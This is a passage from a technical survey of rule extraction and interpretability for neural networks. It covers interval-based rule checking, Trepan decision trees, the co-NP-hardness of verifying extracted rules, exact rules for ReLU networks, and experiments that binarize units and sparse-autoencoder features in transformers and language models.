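The interval methods of Gallant and Thrun keep the hidden units' activations graded. To test a rule, we fix the inputs it mentions and let the others take any allowed value. This gives a range of possible activations for each hidden unit, from which we calculate a range for the output. We accept the rule only if every output in that range agrees with the rule's conclusion.

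For example, the rule "if x₁ and x₂, then the output is on" fixes h₁ at 0.62 in the "at least 3 of 4" network, while h₂ can be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.62. The sum 4h₁ + 4h₂ therefore lies between 3.22 and 4.98. Part of this range is below 3.5, so we reject the rule, which the on/off reading had produced. Adding x₃ as a condition raises the minimum of h₂ to 0.38 and the minimum of the sum to 4.00, so we accept the new rule. The four rules of this kind are together equivalent to "at least 3 of 4".

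Every accepted rule is valid, but some valid rules fail the test. Craven explains that Gallant's method treats the hidden units as independent when it calculates the output's range, although their activations usually depend on the same inputs. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = logistic(4x − 2)
- h₂ = logistic(2 − 4x)
- the output is on if h₁ + h₂ > 0.9

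The two activations always add up to 1, so the output is always on. But each activation can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so their sum could be as low as 0.24 if we treat them as independent. Gallant's test therefore rejects the rule "the output is always on". It can confirm only narrower rules that limit x to part of its range.

Thrun reduces this problem by passing ranges backwards as well as forwards. His method assumes the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. In this example, suppose the output is off, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.9. Since each activation is at least 0.12, neither can exceed 0.78. This restricts x to values between 0.18 and 0.82, which raises the minimum of each activation to 0.22. The maximum then falls to 0.68, the minimum rises to 0.32, and the ranges keep narrowing until the maximum reaches 0.48. At that point x would have to be both above 0.52 and below 0.48, which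 is impossible, so the rule is valid.

Thrun's method can still miss valid rules, because it analyses the layers separately, which makes some ranges wider than necessary. He used it on his robot-arm network to find which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table it is mounted on. He began with a single position, gradually widened the range of each angle, and kept each change that the method could prove safe. One of the resulting rules sets only two upper limits, 90.5 degrees on the second joint and 27.3 degrees on the third, and covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

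Other rules were much narrower, especially close to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions:

| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

All these rules are correct for the network, but 10,000 rules are too many for a person to read. Thrun points out that no finite number would cover every position, because the boundary is curved and each rule covers a box-shaped region. Preserving graded activations avoids false rules, but the resulting set of rules may be long and incomplete.

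### Learning from the answers alone

Trepan, described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, learns a decision tree from the network's outputs and does not use hidden activations. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree, but Trepan considers at least 1,000 before choosing each split. When it has too few, it generates more inputs by drawing values typical of the training data and uses the network to label them.

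The method also chooses which branch of the tree to extend next. For each unfinished branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree disagrees with the network. It then extends the branch with the largest product. This puts the most useful questions first, which matters if the tree must stay small.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and obtained these results on test examples:

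| Problem | Trepan's fidelity | Network's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They were also smaller, averaging between 9 and 12 questions.

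Trepan doesn't round hidden activations, so its disagreements with the network come from approximating a complicated function with a small decision tree. A larger tree might agree more often but would be harder to read.

Trepan's drawback is that its trees do not describe the hidden units. They refer only to a network's inputs and answers, so experts whose rules went into a KBANN network, for example, cannot use them to see how training changed their intermediate conclusions. The trees also cannot show whether two networks that give the same answers reach them in the same way.

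### How hard is it to check an extracted rule?

We may want to know whether a rule holds for every input, whichever method produced it. For a single threshold unit, we only need to add up the weights for the worst-case input. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that the problem is co-NP-complete for a whole network. This means that a counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always decide quickly whether one exists, and most computer scientists believe that no such method is possible.

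Wurm proves this for Boolean networks and for networks of ReLU units, which output their net input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In his Boolean networks, every unit is a threshold unit and every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. The result doesn't cover sigmoid networks. Wurm notes that one would first have to specify whether the network calculates the sigmoid exactly or approximately, and how much computation that takes.

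The proof that checking a rule is hard for ReLU networks turns a logical formula into a network. The network's output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds only if no inputs can satisfy it. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is a standard hard problem. A Boolean network can also compute any such formula, so checking a rule remains hard even if every hidden unit is saturated to exactly on or off, although saturation makes each unit easier to describe.

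Boolean networks differ from ReLU networks in other ways. Confirming a counterexample takes a single run of the network, and with 20 Boolean inputs we can check a rule by trying all of the roughly one million combinations. A ReLU network's inputs can take infinitely many values, so Wurm's proof works with patterns of active and inactive hidden units. The network is linear for a given pattern, and a computer can quickly check whether any input produces that pattern. But 50 hidden units have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

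A Boolean network also has finitely many possible inputs, so we can always describe it exactly by listing its answer for each one, although the list may be too long to read. For ReLU networks with numerical outputs, Wurm proves that no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can determine the output for every input, unless the output is constant. This is because otherwise we can find a small region where the same rules apply throughout but the output varies. If we shift the output slightly within that region, we get a different network that still fits all the rules. The theorem concerns rules whose conclusions mention only the output, such as "the output is between 2 and 3", so it doesn't apply to REFANN's rules, whose conclusions are formulas that include the inputs.

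Wurm's result also helps explain why interval methods miss valid rules. Quickly confirming every valid rule for a ReLU or Boolean network and rejecting every false one would require solving a problem that most computer scientists consider intractable. A fast method must therefore either accept some false rules or, like Gallant's, reject some valid ones.

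## Can units that do not saturate, such as ReLU units, be read as Boolean?

The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent both level off at two limits. Most newer networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its net input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. According to *NN2Rules*, ReLU became the most popular choice after researchers found in 2011 that it helps train deeper networks.

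When a ReLU unit's net input is zero or negative, its activation is exactly 0 and it contributes nothing to later units, so reading it as off introduces no error. But an active unit can have any positive activation, so a unit read as 1 may have an activation of 0.01 or 100. Reading a logistic unit as on or off, by contrast, changes its activation by at most 0.5. Making a ReLU unit steeper does not help, because multiplying its net input by 5 also multiplies its activation by 5.

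A ReLU unit can still be Boolean if its inputs allow only one positive activation value. *NN2Rules* gives the example of a small network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Both hidden units have an activation of 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and 0 for all others, so the on/off reading is exact. We can rarely expect this with numerical inputs.

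### Keeping a formula for "on"

Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- the answer is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5

Once we know which units are on, we can replace each of them with its net input and each of the others with 0. What remains is a linear formula:

| h₁ | h₂ | When this happens | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
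| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 0 | no |
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | yes if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | x₂ − x₁ | yes if x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 |
| on | on | never | – | – |

The answer is therefore "yes" exactly when the inputs differ by more than 0.5.

The on/off states alone are not enough to find this rule. The inputs 0.6 and 0.5 produce the same states as 1 and 0, but the network answers "no" to the first pair and "yes" to the second. If the inputs are spread evenly, the two inputs differ by more than 0.5 in a quarter of cases. Treating the output of every "on" unit as 1 gives "yes" whenever the inputs differ at all, which has a fidelity of only 25%. Treating it as 0.5 or less always gives "no", which has a fidelity of 75%, and no rule based only on the on/off states can do better. But if the inputs are always 0 or 1, the network computes "exclusive or", and the on/off reading makes no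 errors because an "on" unit always outputs 1.

NN2Rules avoids the problem by passing formulas from layer to layer. It works with inputs that fall into categories, so numbers such as ages must first be sorted into ranges. The procedure is:

1. For each unit in the first hidden layer, find combinations of input values that guarantee it is on and combinations that guarantee it is off. Attach the unit's net input, as a formula, to the "on" rules, and 0 to the "off" rules.
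2. For each unit in the next layer, combine one rule from each incoming unit and drop contradictory combinations. Each remaining combination gives a formula for every incoming activation, so we can add them up to get the new unit's net input.
3. Add conditions on the inputs until the sign of this net input is certain. Repeat for later layers until the output.

NN2Rules searches for guarantees in a way similar to SUBSET, but passes the next layer a formula instead of a 1. It also accepts sigmoid hidden units, but approximates them with constant values, so its rules are exact only if the hidden units are ReLUs.

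Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, use the same property to turn a ReLU network into a decision tree. Each node in the tree tests whether one hidden unit's net input is above zero. If not, the method sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero. It then multiplies the remaining weights to express the next layer's net inputs in terms of the original inputs. Each complete path through the tree fixes the state of every hidden unit and ends in a linear formula for the outputs. The method deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other, such as the one in our example where both units are on.

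The exact trees had a fidelity of 100% on all 20 problems that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Ordinary decision trees learned from the networks' outputs had fidelities from about 85% to almost 100%. But an exact tree tests weighted sums of inputs, so it can be as hard to read as REFANN's conditions.

### How many patterns are there?

A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns, and an exact description may need a separate formula for each. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of five units each, which have 1,024 possible patterns, though most of these never occur. Deleting contradictory paths and pruning the trees left an average of about 10 rules for a thyroid problem and 46 for a problem about forged banknotes.

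The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. With two numerical inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Fifty lines can divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so 50 such units can produce at most 1,276 of the roughly 10¹⁵ conceivable on/off patterns. With ten inputs, the limit rises to about 13 billion.

Exact rule lists can be long even for small networks. *NN2Rules* reports results for networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The table counts the rules for one of the two classes, first in full and then only those that apply to at least one training example. The last two columns give the shorter list's fidelity on test examples:

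| Problem | Possible inputs | All rules | Shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists always agree with the network, but nobody can understand a list of 12,802 rules. Shortening a list can remove the rules that someone would need to find the network's faults. For nursery admissions, dropping 38 of the 280 rules hardly affects overall fidelity, but the remaining rules match the network on only about half of its mistakes.

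Listing the patterns is usually infeasible for networks with hundreds or thousands of hidden units, and researchers are again asking how much they would lose by treating "on" as a single value.

### A transformer that checks logical formulas

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small transformer, a network that processes a sequence of symbols in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer passes information between positions in the sequence, and a layer of ordinary hidden units then processes the result at each position.

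The transformer's task was 2-SAT, deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is true when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. The formulas in the study had ten such clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 ways to assign true and false to the variables. The trained network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues found that only 34 of the 512 ReLU units in the second (and last) block mattered for the answer. All 34 raised the network's score for "satisfiable", and each responded mainly to formulas that particular assignments make true. The network therefore seemed to check the possible assignments and answer "satisfiable" if any of them made the formula true.

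To test this explanation, they needed to translate between activations and truth values in both directions:

- When reading a unit, they counted it as true if its activation was above 0.5.
- When replacing a unit, they set its activation to 2 for true and 0 for false.

They also needed to describe when each unit is true. They tried small decision trees and, as a simpler alternative, lists of assignments joined by "or". They then replaced the units' activations with the values that these descriptions predicted and counted how often the network's answer changed. They also replaced the attention layer's direct contribution to the answer with its average. The percentages below are upper limits at 95% confidence:

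| Type of error | Decision trees | Lists joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 units has the wrong truth value | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| The answer changes when "true" becomes 2 | 1.3% | 0.29% |
| The answer changes when "true" becomes 0.5 | 24.9% | 13.5% |

The last two rows use the same descriptions of the units, so the difference between them comes entirely from the number that stands for "true".

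This number matters so much because of the outgoing weights. The network multiplies each unit's activation by a weight of at least 2.9 and adds the result to the score for "satisfiable". The rest of the network lowers this score by up to about 6, and the answer is "satisfiable" only if the total is positive. A unit with a weight of 3 adds 6 if its activation is 2, but only 1.5 if its activation is 0.5. At the lower value, it may take four or more such units to change the answer, so the network rejects many satisfiable formulas that only one or two units recognise.

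The units' real activations match neither 0.5 nor 2. One unit's activation averaged about 1.5 on the formulas that one assignment makes true. With a weight of 3, that adds 4.5 to the score, which may not be enough to determine the answer on its own. But several units often respond to the same formula, and the network adds up their moderate activations. Setting every true unit to 2 makes a single unit sufficient, so the output layer behaves like a logical "or". Compared with using 0.5, this is equivalent to multiplying the units' outgoing weights by four. Like MofN's retraining of the biases, it adjusts the network to fit the Boolean description.

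The on/off states contained almost all the information needed for the answer. When Palumbo and colleagues applied the 0.5 cutoff to the units' actual activations and joined the results with "or", their answer differed from the network's on at most 0.43% of formulas. So 0.5 is a good cutoff for deciding whether a unit is on, even though it is a poor value for the activation of a unit that is on. The right value for that activation depends on what the next layer does with it.

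The table also shows that good answers do not guarantee a good description of the units. The lists joined by "or" were wrong about the units more often than the decision trees but changed fewer of the network's answers, possibly because the lists together cover all 32 assignments. If so, they solve every formula correctly and disagree with the network only on the 0.24% of test formulas it got wrong.

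### On/off values in language models

The 2-SAT network's task had a Boolean solution, which is a reason to expect its units to behave like true-or-false conditions. Language models, by contrast, predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, where many useful properties are a matter of degree.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) studies GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 3,072 GELU hidden units in each of its 12 layers. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The output of an "off" GELU unit is only approximately zero and can fall to about −0.17. Small contributions from thousands of these units can add up.

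Balogh counted a unit as on if its activation was above 0.1. In the last layer, one unit was on for only 0.5% of tokens when a certain group of seven other units were all on, but for 94.7% when all seven were off. This pattern was absent in an untrained copy of the model, so it came from training. It persisted when the cutoff was changed, but was much weaker with a cutoff of 1 because the seven units then counted as on far less often.

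Balogh then compared how well the on/off states and the full activations predict what the layer does. For some tokens, a simple linear formula gives nearly the same result as the layer, while others need more complicated processing. The on/off states distinguished these two groups with 79.2% accuracy and the full activations with 78.8%, so rounding did not reduce accuracy. But the on/off states explained 22% of the variation in the size of the layer's correction, while the full activations explained 36%. This comparison measures what a separate predictor can learn from the units, not how well GPT-2 would work if its own units were limited to two values.

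*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a test that does replace the activations, in transformers with few non-zero weights. Each unit or other internal variable gets its own low value l and high value r, and a step function replaces its activation x:

- l if x is below (l + r)/2
- r otherwise

This avoids assuming that "on" means the same number for every variable. To choose starting values, the researchers try several cutoffs for each variable and average the activations on each side of the cutoff. They then keep the pair of averages that harms performance least.

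They could often binarize the parts of a model that perform a particular task in this way, but the results were very noisy. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more non-zero weights were generally easier to binarize, but those with fewer gave smaller circuits to explain. González and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in much smaller networks.

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct its activations. The autoencoder has more hidden units than there are activations to reconstruct, but only a few of these units may be active at a time. Researchers call the units features and hope that each has a clear meaning. Often the meaning is clear only when a feature is strongly active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one feature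 that responded strongly to documentation inside Python code but weakly to all sorts of text.

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove these unclear weak activations by restricting features to the values 0 and 1 and training them with a surrogate gradient. They applied this to autoencoders and transcoders, which predict the output of part of a model from its input. The binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately, and the language model predicted text less accurately when it used their reconstructions.

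The average binary feature was easier to interpret than the average continuous one, but some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No continuous feature in the comparison was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the binary ones were often harder to interpret than the continuous ones. They suspect that information previously carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent features, and they could not recommend binary features for most purposes.

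Two of their results were more favourable to binary features. In a single run on a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features were easier to interpret even after weighting. After further training, binary features were better than continuous ones for detecting known concepts at three of the four layers tested.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion using two Llama models from Meta. Their training method discourages features from being active too often or duplicating each other. At four of the five layers they tested, it produced more interpretable features than any of the alternatives. They also report that binary values cost no more information than other methods, but their own figures support this only in part:

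| Reconstruction error in Llama 3.2 1B | Layer 9 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary features | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| Continuous features, only the strongest kept | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Continuous ReLU features | 0.0002 | 0.00003 |

The binary autoencoder performed nearly as well as the version that keeps only the strongest features, but its error was 30 times the ReLU version's at layer 9 and more than 1,000 times at layer 14.

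Cho and colleagues recovered some of the loss by combining several binary units into one feature, so that four units gave it 16 possible values. At layer 11, this reduced the error from 0.0110 to 0.0066 and the number of active features from 5,464 to 2,841. They suggest that a binary autoencoder has to split a continuous property, such as the amount of red in a colour, into several on/off features, and that allowing more values merges these into one. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and continuous features and setting the number of each from the data.
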